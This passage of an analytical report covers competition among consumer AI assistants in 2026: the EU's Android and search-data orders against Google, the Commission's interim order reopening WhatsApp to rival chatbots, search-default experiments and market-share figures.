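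| Actions | System integration | Turn off Bluetooth or dim the screen | Yes |
| Resources | Google's on-device models | Summarise text without an internet connection | No |
| Resources | The rival's own on-device models | Run them under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Finish a task while the user does something else | No |

The Commission's list has 11 features, though some accounts refer to 12 of 13. The higher count may come from treating parts of a feature separately, since one wake-word function has its own deadline.

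An assistant can act inside apps through structured integration or screen automation. With structured integration, an e-mail app offers the assistant a defined function, such as "send a message", and the assistant supplies the recipient and the text. This is reliable, but it works only for tasks the app's developer has chosen to support. With screen automation, the assistant opens the app in a separate virtual window and imitates a person's taps and typing. It can use functions the developer never prepared for assistants, but a changed button or menu could cause errors.

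An assistant whose model runs on the phone can respond faster, work offline and keep personal data off a company's servers. The decision gives rivals equal access to Gemini Nano, Google's small model for phones, and lets them install their own models. Google does not have to make this work on phones that lack the hardware, so always-on wake words, for example, will work only on phones that already have the necessary chip.

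Google must provide all 11 features free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It can't restrict them to the default assistant or make users go through unnecessary settings. When Google adds a function to one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini. Google must comply by the release of Android 18, and no later than 1 August 2027. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for different wake words at once, so that a user could call on one assistant for messages and another for directions.

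Google may limit the five restricted features to assistants that meet privacy and security standards, but it can't add commercial conditions. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. Google and independent certifiers will have four weeks to assess each application. A rival that applies on the first day could be ready before August if Google's technical documentation is good enough.

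### The order on search data

The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes a second decision, made on the same day, about search data. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including chatbots that offer search, at a price based on a set formula. The DMA already required Google to share such data, but the Commission considered Google's offer ineffective. DuckDuckGo had complained in 2024 that the offer left out about 99% of distinct searches.

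Anonymising this data is difficult because the rare searches that are often the most useful to share could also identify the people who made them. Every search engine can answer "weather Paris", but a small one may never have received a question about an unusual illness in a particular village. The order requires several layers of anonymisation and lets Google assess serious security and data protection risks before it shares data with a particular company.

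### Google's objections on privacy and security

Google confirmed on 29 September 2026 that it had challenged both decisions at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It warned of "irreversible harm" from the data order (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). Google says rivals could receive personal searches without sufficient anonymisation or safeguards (Sood, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, 2026). An appeal does not by itself suspend an EU decision, so Google still has to prepare for the deadlines.

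The word "irreversible" is fair in one respect, because Google can't take back shared data if someone identifies people in it. The Commission can strengthen the anonymisation later, but only for data that Google has not yet shared. A mistake on Android is easier to correct, because Google could release an update that closes a security hole.

The Android decision also carries serious risks, because an assistant that can read several apps and operate others could do great damage if its maker is dishonest or an attacker takes control of it. Certification reduces this risk for the five restricted features, but it does not cover continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, where rivals get the same access as Google under the same consent rules. Android apps can already ask to use the microphone and camera, but people may agree without thinking about what an assistant could learn over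 months. The assistant can also see messages from their friends, who are not asked for consent.

However, giving Gemini this access carries the same risks. Google can reasonably demand strict standards from other companies, but it does not explain in its objection why no other company could meet them. The Commission's answer is to have independent certifiers apply the same standards to everyone. This will work only if the certifiers are competent and Google's standards are no stricter than necessary.

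### How the two approaches compare

| | US judgment | EU decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Default placement | Google can pay, but separately for each device and entry point, and for one year at a time | Manufacturers can still choose defaults and sell the position |
| Access to Android's functions | No general duty to share | 11 features, free of charge |
| Search data | Index data and user data for qualified competitors | Anonymised search data for search engines and eligible chatbots |
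| Search results and ads | Google must supply them for five years | Not part of the decisions |
| Timing | In force for six years, under appeal | Data from January 2027 and Android by August 2027, under appeal |

The US contract rules were easier to introduce quickly because they restrict what Google can put in its contracts and don't require anyone to redesign a phone. But if a manufacturer sells OpenAI the right to have the power button open its assistant, that assistant may still be able to do less than Gemini. The judgment does little to prevent this, because Mehta rejected a broader proposal to stop Google from favouring its own products.

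The EU decision addresses that gap but requires much more supervision. Somebody has to check whether a rival's wake word works as well as Google's on many different phones, and whether a new Gemini function belongs to one of the 11 features. Google might also delay new functions in Europe, as Apple did when it left Siri AI off iPhones there. The procedure behind the decision does not allow fines, so the Commission would need a separate investigation to punish Google for ignoring it.

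The long deadline could also weaken the decision, because Gemini will have these functions largely to itself for at least a year after the ruling, while people get used to it and give it access to their data. The Commission has dealt with Google's contracts before, including a €4.34 billion fine in 2018 over Android licences that tied Search and Chrome to the Play Store. Android users in the EU also see screens where they can choose a browser and a search engine. But the July decision lets manufacturers preinstall an assistant and accept payment for making it the default. By August 2027, someone in the EU with a new Samsung phone should be able to install ChatGPT and have it order groceries through another app, but they may find Gemini already on the side button because Google has paid for it.

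## WhatsApp and the exclusion of rival assistants

The Commission told Google to build new access for rival assistants on Android within a year. Rivals already had access to WhatsApp until Meta withdrew it, so the Commission only had to order Meta to restore that access. It did so in June 2026, while still investigating whether Meta had broken the law.

### How rivals worked inside WhatsApp

Companies that message customers on WhatsApp connect their systems to it through the WhatsApp Business API. A shop might use it to send order notifications and answer questions. AI companies used the same API to offer their assistants. When OpenAI brought ChatGPT to WhatsApp in December 2024, people saved its phone number as a contact and texted it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT available through traditional phone calls and WhatsApp*. WhatsApp passed each message to OpenAI, which used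 its model to write a reply and sent it back the same way.

Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot were also on WhatsApp, along with smaller assistants. Luzia, a Spanish company, started as a WhatsApp contact in 2023. Poke, made by The Interaction Company of California, is an assistant that people text.

Meta's pricing suited chatbots. A business can reply without a template for 24 hours after a user's latest message, but it needs a template to write first, and Meta usually charges for those. According to Meta (2026), replies within the 24 hours became free in November 2024. A business whose assistant only answered questions therefore paid WhatsApp nothing, however many answers the assistant sent.

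Meta AI was much easier to reach on WhatsApp than ChatGPT was, because Meta had built it into the search bar and group chats. To use ChatGPT, people had to know that it was on WhatsApp and find its number.

### The ban and the first orders

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar companies whose main service was AI from WhatsApp's Business API. The law firm Pinsent Masons said a bank could still use a chatbot for customer support. The new terms applied immediately to companies new to WhatsApp and from 15 January 2026 to those already on it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy*.

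OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. OpenAI asked them to link their phone number to a ChatGPT account before the deadline, because WhatsApp did not let them export their chats. Many had never needed an OpenAI account, so OpenAI could lose touch with them when Meta closed the interface. Microsoft's *Copilot is leaving WhatsApp and other messaging apps* said only "millions" for Copilot.

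Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, according to escadas in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. It added the new terms to that case on 25 November and in December ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy. Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp* reports that Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal.

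The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The complaints came from Poke's developer, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival, according to Foo in *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp*.

In January 2026 Brazil's competition authority, CADE, found initial evidence that Meta dominates instant messaging in the country. WhatsApp has more than 150 million users there and is on 99% of smartphones, according to PPC Land's *EU accuses Meta of using fees to keep AI rivals off WhatsApp*.

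### From a ban to a fee

Meta responded by charging rivals where it had to admit them. The fee began in Italy on 16 February. A week earlier, the Commission had sent Meta its formal objections and warned that it might impose interim measures, temporary orders that apply during an investigation.

Meta replied to the objections on 2 March. Two days later it changed its policy to readmit rivals across the EEA for a fee, and promised to keep the new policy for 12 months. It said this removed the need for an immediate order. The Commission disagreed, and on 15 April it sent further objections, arguing that the fee had the same effect as the ban. It also extended its planned order to Italy. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* gives 5 May as the date of a hearing on the case.

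Meta then stopped charging for a month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Next Web's *Meta offers rival AI chatbots a limited free pass into WhatsApp* reported that Meta also proposed free access up to a usage limit, with a fee beyond it. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access.

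Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) shows how different the rules now are from place to place:

| Where the user's number is registered | General-purpose assistants from other companies | Fee for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Allowed | Charged from 16 February 2026, free since 13 May |
| Rest of the EEA | Allowed | Charged from 11 March 2026, free since 13 May |
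| Brazil | Allowed | Charged since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Allowed | Free since 15 October 2026 |
| Everywhere else | Banned | – |

### What the fee cost in practice

In Europe, Meta charged between €0.0490 and €0.1323, depending on the country, for each message an assistant sent, so an answer split into three messages cost three times as much. TechCrunch's *Meta will allow rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp in Europe* pointed out that conversations with assistants usually involve dozens of messages.

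The table shows the cost of a conversation with 20 replies and of a month with 100 replies. The average ChatGPT user received close to 100 replies a month in mid-2025. The Brazilian rate comes from AI Productivity's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe and Brazil*.

| | One reply | 20 replies | 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest European country | €0.0490 | €0.98 | €4.90 |
| Italy | €0.0572 | €1.14 | €5.72 |
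| Most expensive European country | €0.1323 | €2.65 | €13.23 |
| Brazil | $0.0625 | $1.25 | $6.25 |

Even in the cheapest country, a free assistant would have to earn €4.90 a month from this user to cover the delivery of its replies, plus the cost of running the model. Because the charge is per message, the heaviest users would cost the assistant the most. Poke's developer said it was open to "reasonable" charges but preferred to pay per user (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*).

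The fee also looks high next to Meta's other prices. When Meta introduced it, ordinary businesses paid nothing for the same kind of reply. Since 1 October 2026 they have had to pay too, but much less. In Brazil, Meta based its estimate for these replies on a rate of 0.68 US cents. AI companies pay about nine times that if the March rate for them still applies.

Meta also sells businesses a customer service chatbot, Meta Business Agent, which it says typically costs 4 to 5 cents a message, including the AI and delivery. A company offering a rival assistant in Brazil therefore pays more to have a message delivered than a shop typically pays Meta to write and deliver one.

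Meta charged the fee only where the law forced it to allow providers of general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp, which suggests that it wanted to discourage them rather than make money from them. Meta could argue that an assistant should pay more than a shop because it gets more from WhatsApp, since the conversation is its whole product rather than a way to sell something else. That might justify a higher price, but it wouldn't explain why Meta charged it only in those places.

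### Why the Commission did not wait

To impose interim measures, the Commission must show that the company appears "at first sight" to have broken competition law and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It still has to prove the violation in its main investigation.

The European Commission found that Meta had, at first sight, dominated the EEA market for consumer communication apps since at least January 2023 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Dominance is legal in itself, but it limits what a company may do to its competitors.

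**Refusing access.** Even a dominant company can usually choose whom to do business with. In a 1998 case about newspaper delivery, the EU's Court of Justice set a strict test for forcing such a company to share something with a competitor. The competitor must be unable to do business without it, and the refusal must threaten to eliminate competition.

The Commission describes the Business API as "an infrastructure developed for and previously open to third parties". This wording matters because of a 2025 ruling on Google's Android Auto, a system for using phone apps in cars. The court held that a company that did not build a platform solely for its own use can break the law by shutting out another company's app, even if the app could survive without the platform. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* nevertheless expects the final case to depend on whether WhatsApp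 is indispensable to rivals or merely attractive. The Commission would have much less to prove under the Android Auto rule.

The Commission treated Meta's fee as another way to refuse access, since companies that could not afford it would stay away. Otherwise Meta could comply with any order to admit rivals by setting a price that none of them would pay. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". She gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

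**Urgency.** Antitrust investigations have no legal deadline, and this one could take years. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) says the market might have "tipped" by then, with one company too far ahead for others to catch up. A later decision against Meta could not bring back companies that had already closed, whereas Meta will have lost some fees if the interim measures turn out to be a mistake.

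This argument is much stronger for small assistants than for ChatGPT, which kept gaining users while it was largely absent from WhatsApp. A company like Poke has far less money and few people know its name, so losing access to a popular messaging app for several years could do it lasting damage.

The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys it, the Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

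The Digital Markets Act, the law behind the Android decision, also covers WhatsApp, but the Commission used ordinary competition law instead. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* suggests that it may have done so because the apparent violation was serious and it needed to act quickly. The Commission could act quickly partly because Meta did not have to build anything. Ribera said the Commission was asking Meta to "go back to what they were doing".

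### Meta's objections

When Meta announced the ban, it said that chatbots had increased message volume and put an extra burden on WhatsApp's systems, according to BGR's *50M People Use ChatGPT On WhatsApp*. This is plausible, because a person may exchange more messages with ChatGPT in an evening than with an airline in a year. But Meta did not disclose how much traffic the chatbots caused, and it clearly expects the platform to carry many AI-written replies, since it launched Business Agent there in July 2026. Meta could have eased the strain without a ban by limiting messages or charging only for heavy use, as it proposed in May.

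The Commission rejected this argument in its full decision, published on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

Meta has a good case that ChatGPT does not need WhatsApp. ChatGPT's search feature alone had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. People can also install rival assistants from an app store or open them in a browser. The Commission answers that WhatsApp is a key way to reach consumers in Europe. A company can offer a new assistant to WhatsApp users without persuading them to install an app or create an account, which matters most to little-known companies.

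Meta's third objection was that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get a paid product for free. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The comparison was misleading when Meta made it in June, because businesses paid for marketing messages but not for ordinary replies, which were what the chatbots mostly sent.

The complaint has been more accurate since October, because a shop in Germany now pays for its replies and OpenAI does not. Meta caused this itself by announcing the new charges three weeks after the Commission's order. Still, there is no obvious reason why AI companies should pay less than shops for years. Charging AI companies the same low price as shops would be much harder to describe as a ban. At Brazil's rate of 0.68 cents per reply, 100 replies would cost 68 cents instead of $6.25.

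Ribera replied to the point about large companies by saying that the order gives access to assistants of any size and nationality. She said that half of the complainants were American AI companies and that Europe had about 6,700 AI start-ups, many of which she hoped would use the access.

### The court challenge and the "17 years" claim

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the case as a test of a power the Commission rarely uses.

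Some press reports exaggerated how rarely the Commission issues interim orders. The Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access*, for example, called the Meta order the first of its kind in 17 years. The mistake probably comes from the Commission's press release, which dates the previous interim order, against the chipmaker Broadcom, to 2009. The Commission issued that order in 2019, as Ribera said on the day of the press release, so the gap was seven years. The Meta order is the second under the rules that have applied since 2004.

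An older case is more encouraging for Meta. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sold data on drug sales. A court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the measures. Steptoe expects Meta to challenge the claim that its own case is urgent too. Meta's rivals had left WhatsApp only five months before the order, so the court will have to judge the risk of future harm with little evidence of past harm.

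### Which rivals came back

Within two days of the order, Poke's developer said its assistant would return to WhatsApp in Europe. ChatGPT returned on 13 July, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. People could send it text, voice messages and pictures, and ask it to create images. They did not need a ChatGPT account, but could link one to bring in their history. Notebookcheck reported that the service reached people gradually and that some users said WhatsApp had suspended their accounts.

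Meta had already readmitted rivals for a fee in March and for free in mid-May, but OpenAI returned only after the order guaranteed free access for longer. OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT* page lists the EEA as the only place where ChatGPT is available on WhatsApp again, so OpenAI has stayed out of Brazil, where it would have to pay. This fits the Commission's view that the fee works like a ban. However, the page also does not list Türkiye, where access has been free since October, so cost may not be the only reason.

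OpenAI still wants to reach people through messaging apps. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was also bringing ChatGPT to Kakao in South Korea and to Viber in other markets. It can't offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp in countries such as India, Britain and the US, because Meta allows general-purpose assistants on the app only where the law requires it to.

The Commission's order also leaves Meta AI's place in the app unchanged. Someone in France can message ChatGPT again, but they first have to find its number, while Meta AI is already in the search bar.

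## Whether newcomers can still win users

People whose new phone opens Gemini with the side button can still install ChatGPT, and hundreds of millions of people have installed it. Economists and lawyers disagree about what this means for the next newcomer.

One view is that defaults decide the market, because a rival's quality hardly matters if most people never try it. Large platforms control the places where most people first encounter an assistant, and a newcomer can't easily buy a place there. The *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in the Google search case, argues that a monopolist earns more than companies that compete, so Google will always outbid an entrant for a default. Google can also put AI answers on a page that people already use. These answers reach ChatGPT's users too, since 95% of them still use Google, as The Next Web reported.

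The opposite view is that people seek out the better product. ChatGPT has more users than the Gemini app, although OpenAI had no existing platform to promote it on. Trying another assistant is free, takes a minute and doesn't require giving up the old one. Most Windows users search with Google even though Bing is the default in Edge.

### Experiments on search defaults

Google's large share of searches fits both views, so it can't decide between them. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, separated the explanations with a field experiment. In spring 2024 they recruited US desktop users, 96% of whom mostly searched with Google. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months, and 1,461 people stayed to the end. The researchers assigned Google users at random to different groups:

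| What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default and showed them how to set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those still used Bing after two months |

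Asking Google users to choose a search engine changed almost nothing by itself. When users could earn $10 for trying Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and 33% of those chose to keep it after the payment ended, or about 19% of everyone who got the offer. Of those who kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected. Many Google users had therefore stayed with Google partly because they had never given Bing a proper try.

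The two-day change also shows inertia, since 66% of people were still on Bing after a week and 60% after two weeks. Of those who stayed and were asked why, 38% said they wanted to keep Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

Real preference for Google also mattered, since most people who tried Bing for two weeks went back to Google when asked to choose. Many users hardly cared which engine they used, as a payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31% during the trial. But even $25 raised it only to 74%.

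In the model behind the experiment, people leave a default only if they pay attention and think the alternative's advantage outweighs the cost of switching. The alternative's share is (1 − φ) × *S*, where φ is the proportion of people who never pay attention and *S* is the proportion of the rest who think switching is worthwhile. Allcott and colleagues estimated φ at 34% and found the cost of switching negligible.

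Suppose the same φ applied to a phone's default assistant, and 10% of people thought a rival was better before trying it but 30% did afterwards. The rival's share would start at 6.6%. Making everyone choose an assistant on a screen would raise it to 10%, getting everyone to try the rival would raise it to about 20%, and doing both would raise it to 30%.

The researchers used their estimates to simulate several policies for desktop search. Choice screens in Chrome would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but it would leave each consumer worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many would be stuck with an engine they like less. A better option, making Bing the default at first and asking people to choose later, would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before. Giving Bing Google's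 click data, as the US court ordered Google to do for its rivals, would barely change market shares, though this estimate is more speculative.

The experiment covered only desktop browsers, and switching may be harder on a phone. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes another experiment that includes iPhones and changes some people's default automatically, but data collection was still under way when the paper was written.

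### What choice screens did in Europe

European regulators have tried choice screens on real phones. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimated that changes to Android's search defaults cut Google's share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area, but by more than ten in Russia and Turkey. They attribute the gap to differences in the rules, the number of users affected and the local market. In Russia, for instance, Yandex was already a popular search engine. Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, warns that people have misread this research as proof that choice screens can greatly reduce a dominant company's share.

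Browser choice screens had a larger effect on Firefox, a small rival. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries before and after the screens became compulsory in March 2024. From 15 months on, daily use was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would otherwise have been. Apple showed the screen to existing iPhone users, while on Android it appeared mostly on new phones. In later versions of iOS, the chosen browser also replaced Safari at the bottom of the home screen, which gave Firefox better placement when users chose it.

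Firefox averaged only about 870,000 daily iPhone users in the EU over the four years studied, so Safari lost little when Firefox's use doubled. The data covered only Firefox and came from its maker, Mozilla, which employs two of the study's authors. Still, a change that hardly affects the market leader can double a small company's business.

### Inertia, experience and preference with assistants

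Inertia is probably weaker for assistants that people open themselves. In the search experiment, only 6.6% of users made more than a tenth of their searches on an engine other than their default. By contrast, four in five of the 1,999 US users surveyed in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different ones for different kinds of task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a smaller survey of mostly technical users, found that 82% used at least two.

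Inertia is much stronger for AI Overviews, because people get them without choosing to. It may also grow for other assistants as they store more about each user. Awan and colleagues found that people who started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. This could reflect habit, but people who have left one assistant may be harder to please.

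People's lack of experience with a product holds back little-known companies most. Nearly everyone in Zou's survey had heard of ChatGPT and Gemini, but only 47% had heard of Perplexity. Among people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Some of that gap must come from people choosing an assistant they already trusted, since Zou did not assign anyone to try Claude.

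People's choice of AI assistant depends more on the task than their choice of search engine does. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%. A newcomer can therefore win users by being much better at one kind of task, without persuading them to give up ChatGPT for everything else.

### Market shares in 2026

ChatGPT's share ranges from 46% to 81% depending on what the source counts. In June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported figures from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the underlying estimates of monthly users for May: more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude.

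These shares count a person once for every assistant they use. If ten people use only ChatGPT and five of them start using Gemini too, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 67%, even though it still has all ten users. ChatGPT's share fell below half while its number of users was still growing. Google counted over 900 million Gemini users that month, so Sensor Tower may also be missing some of the ways people reach Gemini.

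Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) compares the seven largest chatbots in October using Similarweb's counts of website visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a count for six assistants that includes phone apps as well as websites. In an earlier Graphite analysis, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, total AI use was four to five times larger with apps included than web-only figures suggested.

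| What the figure measures | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | – | – |
| Website and app sessions, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | not counted | not counted |
| Monthly users added together, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | – | under 5% |
| US AI users who used it in the past month, June 2026 | 86% | 77% | 34% | 35% | 21% |
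| US AI users for whom it is the main assistant, June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Main users as a share of its past-month users | 68% | 33% | 21% | 12% | 3% |

The last three rows come from Zou's survey, which recruited people online and weighted the results to match AI users in the US. The survey therefore can't show how popular Meta AI is in countries where WhatsApp is more important.

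ChatGPT clearly leads among assistants that people choose to open, and its users return often. But these measures leave out AI Overviews, which reach more people than any of the assistants in the table. A company could therefore answer many of people's questions even if they mainly use another company's assistant.

### Why Gemini grew

Similarweb estimated that Gemini's share of visits to AI websites rose from under 9% in June 2025 to 27–28% in May 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from about 76% to 53%. Gemini's share of AI app use on phones also rose, from 14.7% to 25.2% in the year to January 2026, according to the app analysts Apptopia in Fortune (2026).

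Critics attribute Gemini's growth to distribution. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) points to Google's payments to Samsung and its deal with Apple, and argues that Google is repeating the tactics that built its search monopoly. Google credits its products, saying that Nano Banana, an image editor released in August 2025, brought millions of new people to the Gemini app, and that people used the app much more after the Gemini 3 model launched in November.

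The critics' evidence has some weaknesses. The deal with Apple can't explain Gemini's growth before September 2026, when Siri AI came out, and Siri's users don't open the Gemini app anyway. The critics also compare Gemini's monthly users with ChatGPT's weekly ones. They say Anthropic has retreated from competing for consumers, but visits to Claude's website rose 24% in October.

The timing of Gemini's growth also matches the release of better models more closely than its placement on phones. Samsung's side button began opening Gemini in early 2025, but pressing it doesn't open the website, where Similarweb measured much of the growth. Salience reports that Gemini's monthly app users in the US grew 31% in the year to May 2026, compared with 87% for ChatGPT and 349% for Claude. But these estimates may miss people who reach Gemini through the phone's own software, and Google can also send people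 to the Gemini website from Chrome and its other products.

Distribution and quality probably worked together, as they did in the Bing trial. Google could get a huge number of people to try Gemini, and more of them probably stayed when it improved. Nobody has run an experiment to measure how much each contributed. Claude grew quickly without a platform, which suggests distribution was not essential.

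In a brief described by PPC Land, the policy specialists Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali argue that Google's search monopoly paid for the researchers, computers and data behind Gemini. If they are right, Google could have won users with a better product and still have benefited from illegal conduct.

### Microsoft Copilot as a test of placement

Microsoft gave Copilot excellent placement by building it into Windows, Edge and Office, and has mostly run it on very good models from OpenAI, the same family that powers ChatGPT. If placement were enough to win users, Copilot should have become the main assistant for many people who work at a computer.

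Microsoft and Meta got many people to try their AI assistants by building them into existing products, but most relied on another assistant. In Zou's survey, 35% of US AI users had used Copilot in the past month, almost the same as Claude's 34%, even though Anthropic had no operating system or office software to put Claude in. Only 4% used Copilot as their main assistant. Meta AI, which Meta put into four of the world's most popular apps, was the main assistant for 0.6%.

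Paid use at work looks similar. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that it had 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, about 3% of its more than 450 million business subscriptions to Microsoft 365. That number has probably grown since. The low share is partly due to price, since Copilot for business cost up to $30 a month per person on top of the office software.

Copilot's US app users also fell 31% in a year, according to Salience. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Microsoft had renamed its Office app "Microsoft 365 Copilot". Someone who stopped using Office on their phone would therefore count as a lost Copilot user.

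Microsoft's experience shows that a default assistant can fail when people have to open it themselves and already have one they like. It doesn't show that placement is unimportant, because Microsoft has no phone operating system of its own, and Copilot would probably have fewer users without Windows and Office. Microsoft had also reached workers through their employers. Among Copilot users with a paid plan, only 28% paid for it themselves, compared with 79% for ChatGPT.

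### The newcomers' routes to users

Newcomers have done best so far through their own websites and apps, where ChatGPT and Claude both gained large audiences. Attention can fade, though. The Chinese company DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's US download chart in January 2025, but its US app users fell 23% in the year to May 2026, Salience reports. By June it was the main assistant for only 0.6% of US AI users.

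Some newcomers have released their own browsers, which lets them choose the default assistant and have it work on any page the user opens. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, at first only for its most expensive plan, and made it free in October. OpenAI released Atlas for Mac the same month. There is little public evidence that either has taken many users from Chrome, and Google has since added similar features to Chrome. People have to change browsers to use Comet or Atlas, which is a bigger step than opening another website.

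**Devices.** The start-up Humane sold a $699 AI pin that people wore on their clothes, then shut the service down in February 2025, less than a year after the first deliveries. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy former Apple designer Jony Ive's hardware company for about $6.5 billion. In early 2026, OpenAI told a court that its first device would not ship before the end of February 2027. Even a successful device would take years to reach as many people as the iPhone.

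**Deals with phone makers.** Perplexity got its assistant preinstalled on Motorola phones in 2025, though not as the default, and Samsung built it into the Galaxy S26 in 2026 alongside Gemini. The US judgment should make such deals easier. But in June 2026, Perplexity was the main assistant for only about 0.5% of US AI users, and 10% had used it in the past month.

Survey data on phones are hard to interpret. In PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*, 40% of people who used a built-in assistant said they used ChatGPT, the same share as Gemini. PYMNTS attributes this tie to distribution, but ChatGPT is rarely the default on a phone, so the tie could equally show that people seek it out.

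**Deals with mobile operators.** In July 2025 the Indian operator Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid plan. Perplexity's downloads in India jumped, but larger companies soon made similar offers. Google gave 18 free months of its paid plan to customers of Jio, Airtel's rival, and OpenAI made its cheapest paid plan free for a year across India. A newcomer can use a free offer to get people to try its product, much as Allcott and colleagues did by paying people $10, but richer competitors can copy the offer.

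**Workplace sales.** Employers often compare products before buying, and one contract can bring in thousands of users. Anthropic has relied on this route more than most. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by PPC Land, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 88% of 2025 revenue from selling access to models through programming interfaces. Google took 21%, so the two newer companies took about two-thirds, and only 12% went to everyone else. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these results.

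OpenAI began letting other companies offer apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025, starting with well-known companies such as Spotify and Booking.com. A small company can use such an app to reach ChatGPT's users without persuading them to install anything. OpenAI launched a similar feature, plugins, in 2023 and closed it in 2024. It is not yet clear whether many start-ups can build a lasting business this way.

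### OpenAI's position is different from a small entrant's

OpenAI is becoming a platform itself. If a travel start-up offers its planner inside ChatGPT, users deal mostly with OpenAI, which decides when to suggest the app and could later add its own planner. The start-up therefore depends on OpenAI much as OpenAI depends on Apple when ChatGPT runs on an iPhone.

ChatGPT's success is poor evidence about what a new company can do now. When OpenAI released it in 2022, none of the large platforms offered a comparable assistant to the public. A start-up today has to compete with ChatGPT and with free products from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic entered later with Claude and still won users, but it has raised billions of dollars and trains its own leading models. Google is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells it computing power, so Google profits even when users choose Claude over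 Gemini.

As in the WhatsApp case, access to someone else's platform matters much more to small companies such as Poke's developer than to OpenAI. A remedy that gets people to try different products would help small companies more than one that only lets people choose, because few people choose a product they don't recognise.

### When more platforms don't help users

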